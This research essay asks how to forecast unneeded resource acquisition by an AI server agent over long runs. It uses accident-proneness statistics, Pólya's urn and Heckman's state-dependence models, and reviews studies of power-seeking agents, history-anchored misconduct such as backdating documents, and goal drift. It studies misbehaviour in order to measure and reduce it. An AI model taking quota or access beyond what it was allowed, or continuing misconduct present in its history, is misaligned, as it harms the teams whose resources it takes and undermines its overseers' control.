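Finding no acquisitions in 168 probes multiplies the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by 0.43, which is useful evidence. It multiplies the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by 0.92, which is hardly any. Yet over 200 opportunities, the chance of at least one acquisition is 18% at a 0.1% rate and 10% at a 0.05% rate, and the owner might well care about that difference.

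These calculations treat the 168 attempts as independent, which they probably weren't. If the three repeats of each task and variant always gave the same result, there would be only 56 independent observations, and the upper limit on $p$ would rise to 5.2%. If the result depended on the task alone, there would be only seven, and the limit would be 35%. The attempts were presumably much less dependent than that, but there is no way to estimate the dependence from a record with no positives.

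Zhao (2026) mentions in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that runs launched together might agree because of shared infrastructure and nearly deterministic sampling. Attempts at the same task also tend to agree. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a gap of 14.8 percentage points between the two Gemini models and the other eight. Treating every attempt as independent gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 19 points for that gap, but the interval was 5.2 to 26.6 points when the researchers resampled whole tasks.

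A test that finds some acquisitions also leaves a wide range of plausible rates. Six acquisitions in 300 independent probes give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Over 200 opportunities, the chance of at least one acquisition is then between 77% and nearly 100%, so the owner can be fairly confident that one will happen, but the expected count ranges from 1.5 to 8.6.

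To put the two sources of uncertainty about the count together, add the variance that remains when $p$ is known to the variance that comes from estimating $p$ with $m$ probes:

$$np(1-p) + n^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{m} = np(1-p)\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right).$$

This approximation is poor when the test has few or no positives. Here it raises the standard deviation from 2.0 acquisitions to 2.6. When the run is much longer than the test, the second term dominates.

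### Which results survive when choices are linked

Let $p_t$ now be the share of all runs in which the agent acquires at opportunity $t$. Then the expected count is $E[K] = p_1 + \dots + p_n$, even if the choices aren't independent. Suppose an agent with two opportunities acquires at both in 3% of runs, only at the first in 1%, and only at the second in 2%. It averages $2(0.03) + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.09$ acquisitions per run. Its rates at the two opportunities are 0.04 and 0.05, which add up to the same number because each run with two acquisitions counts once towards each rate.

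But the rates $p_t$ must be the ones the agent actually has during the run. If an early acquisition makes later ones more likely, the later $p_t$ include that increase. An isolated probe doesn't measure it, so multiplying $n$ by the probe rate gives the wrong count.

The chance of at least one acquisition is much more sensitive to dependence. Without further assumptions, it can be anywhere from the largest single $p_t$ to the sum of them all, capped at 100%. For 200 opportunities at 2%, the chance is 98% if they are independent, but only 2% in the earlier case where two copies in 100 take quota every time. The expected count is four in both. Dependence can also raise the chance. For example, an agent might take one permanent quota increase at a random point among 50 opportunities and then need nothing more. Its rate is 2% at each opportunity, so the constant-rate forecast is 64%, but every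 run contains an acquisition.

When the expected count is far below one, the upper bound is useful by itself. With 50 opportunities at 0.1% each, the chance of at least one acquisition can't exceed 5%, no matter how the choices are linked. If the choices are independent, the chance is 4.9%.

Even weak dependence has a large effect on the spread. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) considers a task of $T$ steps that each fail with probability $\epsilon$, where every pair of failures has covariance $\rho\epsilon^2$. The number of failures then has variance

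$$T\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + T(T-1)\rho\epsilon^2.$$

The second term grows roughly with the square of $T$. If we apply the formula to acquisitions instead of failures, $\rho = 1$ means that an agent is twice as likely to acquire at both of any two given opportunities as it would be under independence. With 200 opportunities and a 2% acquisition rate, this raises the standard deviation of the count from 2.0 to 4.5, while the mean stays at four.

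*Beyond pass@1* argues that positive correlation makes a run without failures less likely than independence would, which is not true in general. With two steps, positive correlation always makes such a run more likely, because it concentrates failures in the same runs. In the extreme case, where a run fails at every step or at none, a failure rate of 2% per step leaves 98% of runs without failures, whatever their length. For 200 steps at that rate, the paper's formula for the upper bound gives practically zero.

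*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of linked requests to software services, compares a constant-rate forecast with observed results for ordinary failures. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7%. In the pooled results, the forecast and observed rates were both about 84% for chains of two, but for chains of 20 the forecast was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. The grading may explain part of the gap. A chain's score depends on the final subtask and on the earlier checks that later work relies on, so an intermediate failure that counts in a separate test may not count in a chain. A forecast of acquisitions could have the same problem if it counted every unneeded permission acquired in the probes but only the permissions still held at the end of the run.

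### When the forecast is a sensible first estimate

The evidence on whether a constant hazard describes agents comes from task failure, and it is less clear than it first looked. Ord showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human roughly fitted agents' results on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If that chance is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about 0.25.

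Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. The curve's shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a falling one. Hamilton estimated it at around 0.6 for most AI agents.

Zhao objects that a single success curve can't show whether the hazard is constant within each task. If every task has its own constant hazard, high-hazard tasks fail early, and the average hazard among the rest falls. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and obtained a shape of 0.53 from the combined curve. So Hamilton's estimates don't rule out a constant hazard within each task, but they do make it risky to apply one average rate to all tasks. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right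 for acquisition too.

The forecast should work best when the long run is a collection of short, separate jobs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study deployments in which each query starts afresh and has its own probability of producing a bad output. They use the product formula for unequal rates and assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. Even so, when they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in much larger simulated deployments, their better method was off by a factor of about 20 on average (a mean error of 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The forecast was difficult because a few unusually risky queries can account for much of the total risk, and a small test may contain none of them. Linked choices can't explain the error, because the researchers sampled each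 output separately.

A company that gives its server agent 200 separate jobs, each with a fresh context and ordinary permissions restored beforehand, could reasonably start from the constant-rate forecast if its probes resemble the opportunities in those jobs. For one month-long session in which the agent keeps its history and whatever it has taken, the expected count is still a reasonable first guess if nothing suggests that the rate changes during the session. But the 98% chance of at least one acquisition at a rate of 2% and the standard deviation of two are much less reliable for such a session. To turn the count into holdings, the company must also assume a typical size for each acquisition. At 10 permanent GPUs each, four acquisitions would leave the agent with 40 extra GPUs, provided that what it already holds doesn't change how much it can take next.

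## If acquisitions cluster in some runs, did the model change or did the runs differ from the start?

Suppose the company has logs from many month-long runs of its server agent, and most of the acquisitions come from a few of the runs. An agent that has already acquired something is then more likely to acquire at a later decision than one that hasn't, so the choices aren't independent. One explanation is heterogeneity, meaning fixed differences in $p$ between models, tasks or runs. Perhaps a few runs fell in months when quota was very short, so $p$ was high from the first hour. The other explanation is state dependence, where $p$ changes because of something that happened earlier in the run. For example, once the agent has borrowed quota, it may treat the record of the loan as a precedent when the next job doesn't fit within its quota.

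### Accident-prone drivers

Statisticians ran into this problem in accident records. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, studied repeated accidents and attacks of disease. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, summarise the assumptions that became customary. Each person has a fixed accident rate $\lambda$, and their yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events occur independently at a steady average rate. The rate varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Under these assumptions, a driver who had three accidents last year is more likely than average to have one this year because three accidents suggest a high $\lambda$, even though the accidents did not change his driving.

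In the mathematician George Pólya's model, by contrast, everyone starts out equal and each accident changes the chance of the next, an effect that statisticians called contagion. Both this model and the one with fixed differences lead to a negative binomial distribution of accident counts, which fitted Newbold's data on London bus drivers well. Even a perfect record of how many drivers had no accidents, one accident, two accidents and so on would fit both models equally well, a problem that Neyman (1979) calls non-identifiability in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*. He recalls expecting the two models to predict very different distributions, in which case Newbold's data could have settled which was right.

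The economist James Heckman studied the same question in employment records, where people who have been unemployed before are more likely to be unemployed again. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) calls this true state dependence if an otherwise identical person without the earlier spell of unemployment would behave differently later, and spurious state dependence if the earlier spell only reflects a lasting difference that nobody measured. He credits Bates and Neyman with showing that researchers need each individual's history over time, not just total counts, to tell the two apart.

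Heckman explains how to use such histories with a simple regression. With acquisitions in place of employment, it is

$$X_{it} = \phi_i + \delta K_{i,t-1} + u_{it},$$

where $X_{it}$ is 1 if the agent in run $i$ acquires at opportunity $t$, $K_{i,t-1}$ is the number of acquisitions it has already made in that run, and $u_{it}$ is noise. The term $\phi_i$ gives each run its own baseline, and $\delta$ is the effect of each earlier acquisition. If an analyst uses one baseline for all runs, the lasting differences between them end up in the noise. They are correlated with $K$, so the estimate of $\delta$ comes out too high.

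Both explanations can be partly right. Heckman found that, among married women past their childbearing years, earlier employment still predicted current employment after he accounted for differences between the women. With poorer controls for those differences, the estimated effect of earlier employment was far too large.

### Seven models whose rates never change

The corrected power-seeking rates from *SysAdmin*, the benchmark of chained server tasks, show how much heterogeneity alone can distort a forecast. The right-hand column below gives each model's constant-rate forecast, counting each task as one opportunity.

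| Model | Corrected rate per task | Chance of any case in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 54.3% |
| Grok-4 | 0.78% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| Average | 1.42% | 53.7% |

A forecaster who pools the models and uses their combined rate of 1.42% gets a 76% chance of at least one case in 100 tasks, while the average of the seven separate forecasts is only 54%. The expected number of cases is 1.42 either way, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would produce about 5.6 per 100 tasks, mostly in runs that already contained one. The gap between the forecasts depends heavily on that model, whose rate Azarm and colleagues attribute partly to hallucination. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pooled forecast is 52% and the average of the separate forecasts is 46%.

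Suppose an analyst has the pooled logs but not the model names. The chance of a violation on a randomly chosen model's first task is 1.42%. If a violation occurs, the chance of another on that model's next task is 3.6%, because the model is now more likely than not to be Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 100 tasks without a violation, the chance on the next task is 0.5%. Each model's rate is constant in this calculation, but the analyst could mistakenly conclude that the first violation weakened the model's restraint and that a long run without one strengthened it.

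Restoring the model names would solve this problem, but analysts can't label every relevant difference. Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. One possible reason is that some tasks are both long and tempting. To account for this, the researchers gave each task its own baseline, much as in Heckman's regression, and the association with turns remained. But within individual models, it was significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, not for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini or Grok-4 Fast. A longer task also gives the model more chances to do something excessive, and excessive actions use up turns. So the result rules out differences between tasks as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that power-seeking early in a task leads to more of it later.

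### Pólya's urn

In some cases even complete logs can't separate the two explanations. Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, describes an urn that Pólya devised to illustrate contagion. Suppose the urn for the server agent starts with 1 acquisitive ball and 19 restrained ones. At each opportunity someone draws a ball at random, and the agent acquires if the ball is acquisitive. The ball then goes back into the urn along with another of the same colour. After $n$ draws, $k$ of them acquisitive, the chance that the next is acquisitive is

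$$\frac{1+k}{20+n}.$$

The chance is 5% at the first opportunity. At the second it is 2/21, or 9.5%, if the agent acquired at the first, and 1/21, or 4.8%, if it didn't. Averaged over all runs, the rate at the second opportunity is

$$\frac{1}{20}\cdot\frac{2}{21} + \frac{19}{20}\cdot\frac{1}{21} = 5\%.$$

The average acquisition rate stays at 5% at every later opportunity, so the expected number of acquisitions over 100 opportunities is five, as in the constant-rate forecast.

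The rest of that forecast fails. The chance that the agent never acquires in 100 opportunities is

$$\frac{19}{20}\cdot\frac{20}{21}\cdot\frac{21}{22}\cdots\frac{118}{119} = \frac{19}{119},$$

or 16%, because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. With independent choices it would be 0.6%. Feller also gives the variance, from which the standard deviation of the count is 5.2 instead of 2.2. About 16% of runs contain ten or more acquisitions, against 3% under independence.

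An urn of this kind has pure state dependence, meaning that all runs start out identical and differ later only because of what the agent did. Under pure heterogeneity, each run has its own fixed rate $\theta$. If these rates follow a Beta(1,19) distribution, with density $19(1-\theta)^{18}$, the average rate is again 5%. Half of the runs have a rate below 3.6%, and one in ten has a rate above 11%.

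Consider the chance that the agent acquires at the first opportunity and declines at the second. With the urn it is $\frac{1}{20}\cdot\frac{19}{21}$, or 19/420. With fixed rates it is the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ over the Beta distribution, which is also 19/420. The two calculations agree for a log of any length. If the log contains $k$ acquisitions among $n$ opportunities, in any particular order, then

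$$\frac{(1\cdot 2\cdots k)\,\big(19\cdot 20\cdots(18+n-k)\big)}{20\cdot 21\cdots(19+n)} = \int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,19(1-\theta)^{18}\,d\theta.$$

The left side multiplies the chances of the individual draws from the urn, and the right side averages over the fixed rates. Every possible log therefore has the same probability under both explanations. Even a million logs, each complete and in order, would give the company no evidence about which was true. This is worse than the bus drivers' case, where researchers were limited by having only counts.

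Following a single urn makes the equivalence easier to believe. An extra ball changes the rate a lot when the urn holds 20 balls, but by less than one percentage point when it holds 120. So each run's rate settles at a level that depends mostly on luck in the early draws. A run that settled at 12% by luck looks just like a run that had a rate of 12% all along.

The exact match depends on acquiring and declining having equally strong effects on later choices. In the urn that Heckman uses to illustrate state dependence, only one colour gets extra balls. If acquiring added a ball and declining added nothing, the chance of acquiring and then declining would be 4.52%, and the chance of the reverse order would be 4.75%. Fixed rates make the two orders equally likely, so enough logs could rule out fixed rates in that case.

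It couldn't rule out rates that drift for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Heckman also describes an urn for this case, in which someone swaps part of the contents at random after each draw, whatever its colour. Recent choices then predict the next one better than old choices do, though none of them affects it. For the server agent, the swap might correspond to another team returning some quota halfway through the month. Nobody has established which of these urns, if any, resembles a language model agent.

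### The same dispute over task failure

Researchers who study whether agents finish their tasks have had a similar argument. Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant hazard fits the data if a task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, but he noticed that the human results didn't fit. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord offered two possible explanations. People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, so the hazard really changes as they work. Or the hazard may only appear to fall because the graph combined people of different abilities, which can happen even if each person's hazard is constant.

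Ord acknowledged in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents. When he later dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate, he still concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If this were true within a single task, an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

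Zhao shows that the curve doesn't support this conclusion. His objection goes beyond the possibility, already familiar, that many constant hazards add up to a falling one. Suppose the hazard that an agent accumulates over a task of length $t$ is

$$\Lambda = Z\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^k,$$

where $Z$ is the difficulty of the particular task and $s$ sets the time scale. The agent succeeds with probability $e^{-\Lambda}$. The hazard falls during the task if $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. METR, whose data Ord used, summarises an agent's success rate across tasks with the curve

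$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and $\beta$ sets the steepness.

Zhao proves that any $k$ at or above $\beta$ can produce this curve exactly, given a suitable spread of difficulties. When $\beta$ is 0.8, for example, a falling hazard ($k = 0.8$), a constant hazard ($k = 1$) and a rising hazard ($k = 2$) can all produce the same curve, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. The rising hazard can stay hidden because the difficulties vary so widely that the agent still succeeds at the easiest tasks at lengths where it fails most others. In this model, a $\beta$ above 1 would rule out a constant or falling hazard, but no value of $\beta$ could rule out a rising one.

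Likewise, if first acquisitions became rarer in the company's logs as the month went on, this might simply be because the more acquisitive runs had already made theirs.

### What a second run of the same task adds

Zhao gets around the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. The argument goes as follows:

1. Give the agent the same task twice. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that both succeed is the single-run chance squared.
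2. The single-run chance is $e^{-\Lambda}$, and squaring it gives $e^{-2\Lambda}$. Succeeding twice is therefore exactly as hard as succeeding once at a longer version of the task that contains twice the hazard.
3. If the hazard is constant, a version with twice the hazard is twice as long. If the hazard rises with $k = 2$, the version only needs to be about 1.4 times as long. If it falls with $k = 0.8$, the version must be about 2.4 times as long.
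4. This factor, $2^{1/k}$, is the same for easy and hard tasks, so it survives averaging over tasks of unknown difficulty.

The curve for two successes is then the ordinary curve moved along by that factor:

$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

An agent that succeeds half the time on 60-minute tasks would succeed in both of two runs half the time on tasks of 30 minutes if its hazard is constant, 42 minutes if $k = 2$, and 25 minutes if $k = 0.8$. Agents in all three cases could have the same single-run curve.

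Zhao applied the method to METR's public data and found no evidence of falling hazards in his main analyses. For GPT-5, in the older of two releases, he estimated a factor of about 1.23 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45). A constant hazard would give 2. The intervals for the five strongest models in that release all lay below 2, even when he used only pairs of runs launched at different times. In the newer release, the same was true of three models out of five. But it was true of none out of ten when he used all pairs of runs in the newer release and kept only tasks whose human times were baseline measurements instead of estimates.

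These estimates rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The most fragile is probably that runs of the same task are independent. If runs agree more often than the task's difficulty explains, the extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. Zhao tested for such correlation among runs launched together and found no clear sign of it, but in his simulations the test detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 no more than 13% of the time.

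The method also requires short and long tasks to have the same spread of difficulty. Interpreting $k$ as something that happens during a task requires a further assumption, that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. METR's data contain each task at only one length. If long tasks are harder per minute from the start, the estimates of $k$ would look the same even though nothing went wrong with the agent as it worked. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors to see their effects.

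### Running the same month twice

Pairs of runs can also help explain why acquisitions cluster. Suppose the company starts the server agent twice with the same prompt, permissions and backlog of jobs. If fixed differences come from those starting conditions, both runs have the same $\theta$. With the Beta(1,19) distribution, the chance that both go 100 opportunities without an acquisition is 19/219, or 8.7%. With the urn, each run starts afresh, so the chance is $(19/119)^2$, or 2.5%. The company could tell the two explanations apart after a few hundred pairs, but not from any number of single logs. Correlation between runs would mislead it here too, by making paired runs agree for reasons unrelated to their starting conditions.

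Finding no agreement within pairs wouldn't show that one acquisition leads to the next, because runs of the same agent on the same task can diverge very early, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. For example, a server agent might write in its notes on the first day that quota is the main bottleneck, while the same agent in the paired run writes that the disks are slow. The agent with the note about quota might then acquire more all month, even if its earlier acquisitions had no influence on its later ones. The difference between the runs would have arisen after the start, but from the notes rather than the acquisitions.

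The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Accident researchers hoped to use fixed differences between people for selection, and Bates and Neyman mention attempts to staff hazardous jobs only with people who had had few or no accidents. A company could screen its agent set-ups in the same way. Suppose it tried many set-ups for 100 opportunities each and kept those that never acquired anything. The chosen set-ups would then have an acquisition rate of 0.8% if rates were fixed, but under the urn model the rate would return to 5% as soon as a new run began.

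Bates and Neyman also wanted to use minor accidents to predict severe ones, since a pilot's first severe accident is often the last. They assumed that each person's expected number of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of their expected number of severe ones. That assumption seems risky for agents. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash readily took another team's credits but never used the elevated account, so a company that screened for one kind of acquisition could easily miss another.

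Changing an agent's history is useful only if its choices depend on that history. Heckman gives the example of short-term programmes against unemployment. Edmund Phelps argued that they also lower long-run unemployment, because people who keep working don't lose valuable experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed that people differ in their tendency to become unemployed and that past unemployment has no effect of its own. In that case, the programmes would not lower long-run unemployment. Both views fit the fact that the same people keep losing their jobs.

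For the server agent, the owner might undo each acquisition and delete the record of it, or might restore the entire starting state after every opportunity. The table gives the results over 100 opportunities.

| What the owner does | Urn: expected count | Urn: chance of none | Fixed rates: expected count | Fixed rates: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 16% | 5 | 16% |
| Removes every trace of each acquisition | 1.8 | 16% | 5 | 16% |
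| Restores the starting state each time | 5 | 0.6% | 5 | 16% |

With fixed rates, neither removing the traces of acquisitions nor a full reset changes the agent's later choices. With the urn, removing the traces of acquisitions cuts the expected count by almost two thirds, because restrained balls accumulate while the number of acquisitive balls stays at one. A full reset also removes the added restrained balls, so the expected count stays at five and the chance of at least one acquisition rises from 84% to 99.4%.

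## Does an acquisitive action make the next one more likely?

In Pólya's urn, declining made the agent less likely to acquire, which balanced the effect of acquiring and kept the average rate at 5%. Suppose instead that only acquisitions change the agent, and that it acquires at 1% of opportunities until its first acquisition and at 10% afterward. An evaluator who started every probe with no acquisitions in the agent's record would find only the 1% rate.

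### A rate that jumps after the first acquisition

Let $p_0$ be the rate before the first acquisition and $p_1$ the rate after it. At opportunity $t$, the agent still has a clean record in $(1-p_0)^{t-1}$ of runs. Adding up these shares gives $C$, the average number of opportunities it meets with a clean record:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_0)^{t-1} = \frac{1-(1-p_0)^n}{p_0}.$$

The agent meets the other $n-C$ opportunities after its first acquisition, and at each of those its rate is higher by $p_1-p_0$. The expected count is therefore

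$$E[K] = np_0 + (n-C)(p_1-p_0).$$

With 10 opportunities, $C$ is 9.56, which leaves 0.44 opportunities after the first acquisition. The expected count is $0.10 + 0.44 \times 0.09 = 0.14$. With 200 opportunities, $C$ is 86.6, and the expected count is $2 + 113.4 \times 0.09 = 12.2$.

| Opportunities | Met with a clean record | Met after the first acquisition | Count at a constant 1% | Count if the rate jumps to 10% |
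|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 113.4 | 2.0 | 12.2 |

Short runs show little of this feedback because most of them end before the higher rate applies. Fewer than one in ten runs of ten opportunities contains an acquisition. Across 100 such runs, the expected count is about 14 acquisitions, compared with 10 without feedback, and the count varies by about three by chance. An evaluator who treated the 14 as a constant rate of 1.4% would forecast 2.8 acquisitions in a run of 200 opportunities, but the expected number is 12.2.

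The feedback doesn't change the chance that the agent acquires at least once in 200 opportunities, which is 87% either way. But it raises the standard deviation of the number of acquisitions from 1.4 to 7.6, because the higher rate applies to 190 opportunities if the agent first acquires at opportunity 10 and to only 10 if it first acquires at opportunity 190.

The evaluator could learn more by looking separately at decisions that follow a first acquisition. The 100 short runs would include about 44 of these, with about four acquisitions among them instead of 0.4. However, a mixture of acquisitive and restrained runs would also raise that count. To measure the effect of an acquisition, the evaluator has to change whether the history contains one and keep everything else the same.

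### Wrong answers in the history

When an agent acquires a resource, a record of the acquisition also stays in its context. Experimenters can study the effect of this record alone by giving the agent a prefilled history, which contains earlier actions that they wrote themselves or copied from another model. An agent's own history contains only actions it produced in that run.

Sinha and colleagues used edited histories to study arithmetic mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

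As such a run goes on, the context gets longer and contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any remaining decline in accuracy must come from length. This decline almost disappeared in the largest models (more than 200 billion parameters). But accuracy still fell in both the largest and the smaller models as the researchers put more errors into the history. The researchers scored each update against the model's own previous total, so one wrong total didn't automatically make the later turns wrong.

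Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It is a form of state dependence that arises because the model reads its own earlier outputs. Versions of Qwen3 that generate reasoning before they answer didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may have weakened its tendency to continue the text in its context. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the model to work out each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models never referred to their earlier answers.

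Models without reasoning did better when the researchers removed older turns from the context. Removing them works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest value, but a server agent needs a record of which jobs it has promised to run. Asking the models to recheck their earlier answers didn't solve the problem.

These results show that changing the history alone can change what a model does next, and that a test on a clean history can miss this completely. They can't be used to estimate how much one acquisition raises the chance of another, because arithmetic mistakes are failures of capability and a model gains nothing by making them.

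A wrong entry can also persist without any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, keep a ledger in which every line began with a count of the records so far. Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. In another 20 runs, each message after the edit included the true count, and the model returned to it within two steps. Without such an edit, the same model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, so relying on its own history kept the count accurate as long as that history was correct.

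Something similar might happen if the server agent's log listed borrowed quota as part of its normal allowance. The agent could keep using the quota for weeks without deciding to take it again. Stating the real allowance in every prompt might prevent this, although Serval's experiment tested a simple counter and one small model.

### Three harmful actions and an instruction to be consistent

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) studied misconduct using 100 short scenarios he wrote, each with a prefilled history of three harmful actions that the agent had supposedly taken. In one scenario, the agent has bought a leaked exam paper and used it to plan its studying, and a classmate now asks whether it will keep using the paper. The model picks one of four actions: repair the damage, ask for outside review, continue the misconduct, or make it worse.

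Rodríguez Salgado tested seventeen models on every scenario under two system prompts. The neutral prompt only instructed the model to choose an action. The second prompt added that the model's behaviour "MUST stay consistent with the strategy shown in the prior history." Further runs used the second prompt with fewer harmful actions in the history. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each of three models chose a harmful action.

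| Model | Neutral prompt, three harmful actions | "Consistent" prompt, none harmful | "Consistent" prompt, one harmful | "Consistent" prompt, three harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | at most 7% | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | at most 3% | at most 3% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also rose from 0% under the neutral prompt to more than 90% under the other prompt. Smaller models changed much less, with GPT-5.4 nano rising from 4% to 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that large models' skill at working from examples also makes them better at extending a harmful pattern.

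Few owners would tell an agent to stay consistent with its own misconduct, so the neutral prompt is closer to the server agent's situation. With that prompt, the four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI made no harmful choices in 100 scenarios each. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper limit on each model's rate of harmful choices is about 3%. This is evidence against a jump to 10% in those models, at least for blatant misconduct. Borrowing another team's unused quota is milder, and a model might be more willing to repeat it.

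Gemini's 76% is harder to interpret. The harmful history may have caused it, or Gemini may often choose harmful actions in these scenarios whatever the history. Testing a neutral prompt with a safe history would distinguish these explanations, but Rodríguez Salgado ran safe histories only with the "consistent" prompt. Gemini's 4% in that condition isn't its ordinary rate, because Gemini had instructions to continue a safe strategy. The 76% also fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options, so it depends partly on their order.

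Other features of the design limit what a forecaster can take from it:

- Rodríguez Salgado turned off the models' reasoning wherever the provider allowed this. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the arithmetic experiment, and he doesn't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the effect here.
- In histories with one or two harmful actions, those actions always came last. The experiment can't show whether an acquisition at opportunity 20 would still matter at opportunity 90.
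- Each model made one decision per scenario and never saw its consequences.
- The rates weren't very stable. Opus 4.7 chose harmful actions in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment and in about 70% when Rodríguez Salgado repeated what appears to be the same condition in a second experiment.

Some of the choices escalated the earlier behavior instead of repeating it. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an advisor asks for the raw data. Under the "consistent" prompt, 13 of the 17 models chose a harmful action, and nine of those 13 chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned. If acquisitions escalated like this, they would grow in size as well as number, and a two-rate model of the count would miss the growth in size.

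### Drift after a long detour

Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions move away from the goal it was given. Experiments on goal drift are closer to a long run than a single decision is, and they also measure what the agent holds. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one set-up, the agent's lasting goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. Similarly, the server agent's owner might tell it to collect quota for a product launch and return to normal afterwards.

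All four models in the study drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). These models are now old, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the environment to compare newer ones.

The study measured two kinds of drift after the profit phase: buying more of the wrong stocks and failing to sell the ones the agent already held. Failure to sell was consistently the larger problem. As the profit phase got longer, Claude 3.5 Haiku still bought almost none of the wrong stocks but kept more of the ones it already held.

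Arike and colleagues also tried to find out why longer phases caused more drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, there was much less drift in nearly every case, so length alone explained little. They then replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these examples. They treat this as only suggestive evidence that the agents were matching patterns in the context, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. Another problem is that an agent that copied random strings would stop using its trading tools, and the drift score would count this as failure to follow the goal.

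In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models. They told each agent to maximise profits and sent it messages that pushed it towards environmental goals. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps.

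Several models that had been reliable now drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal after taking over. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. A forecast based only on the first 30-step test would have given nearly all of these models the same low rate.

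Models behaved differently when given the same history, but Menon and colleagues used only one drifting run for this comparison, so the result may depend on the details of that run. The agent also kept receiving messages that opposed the goal and contained praise for drifting, and part of the effect may have come from these messages rather than the record of past trades. In a second environment, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered after taking over, and only Qwen3-235B drifted notably in the corresponding test.

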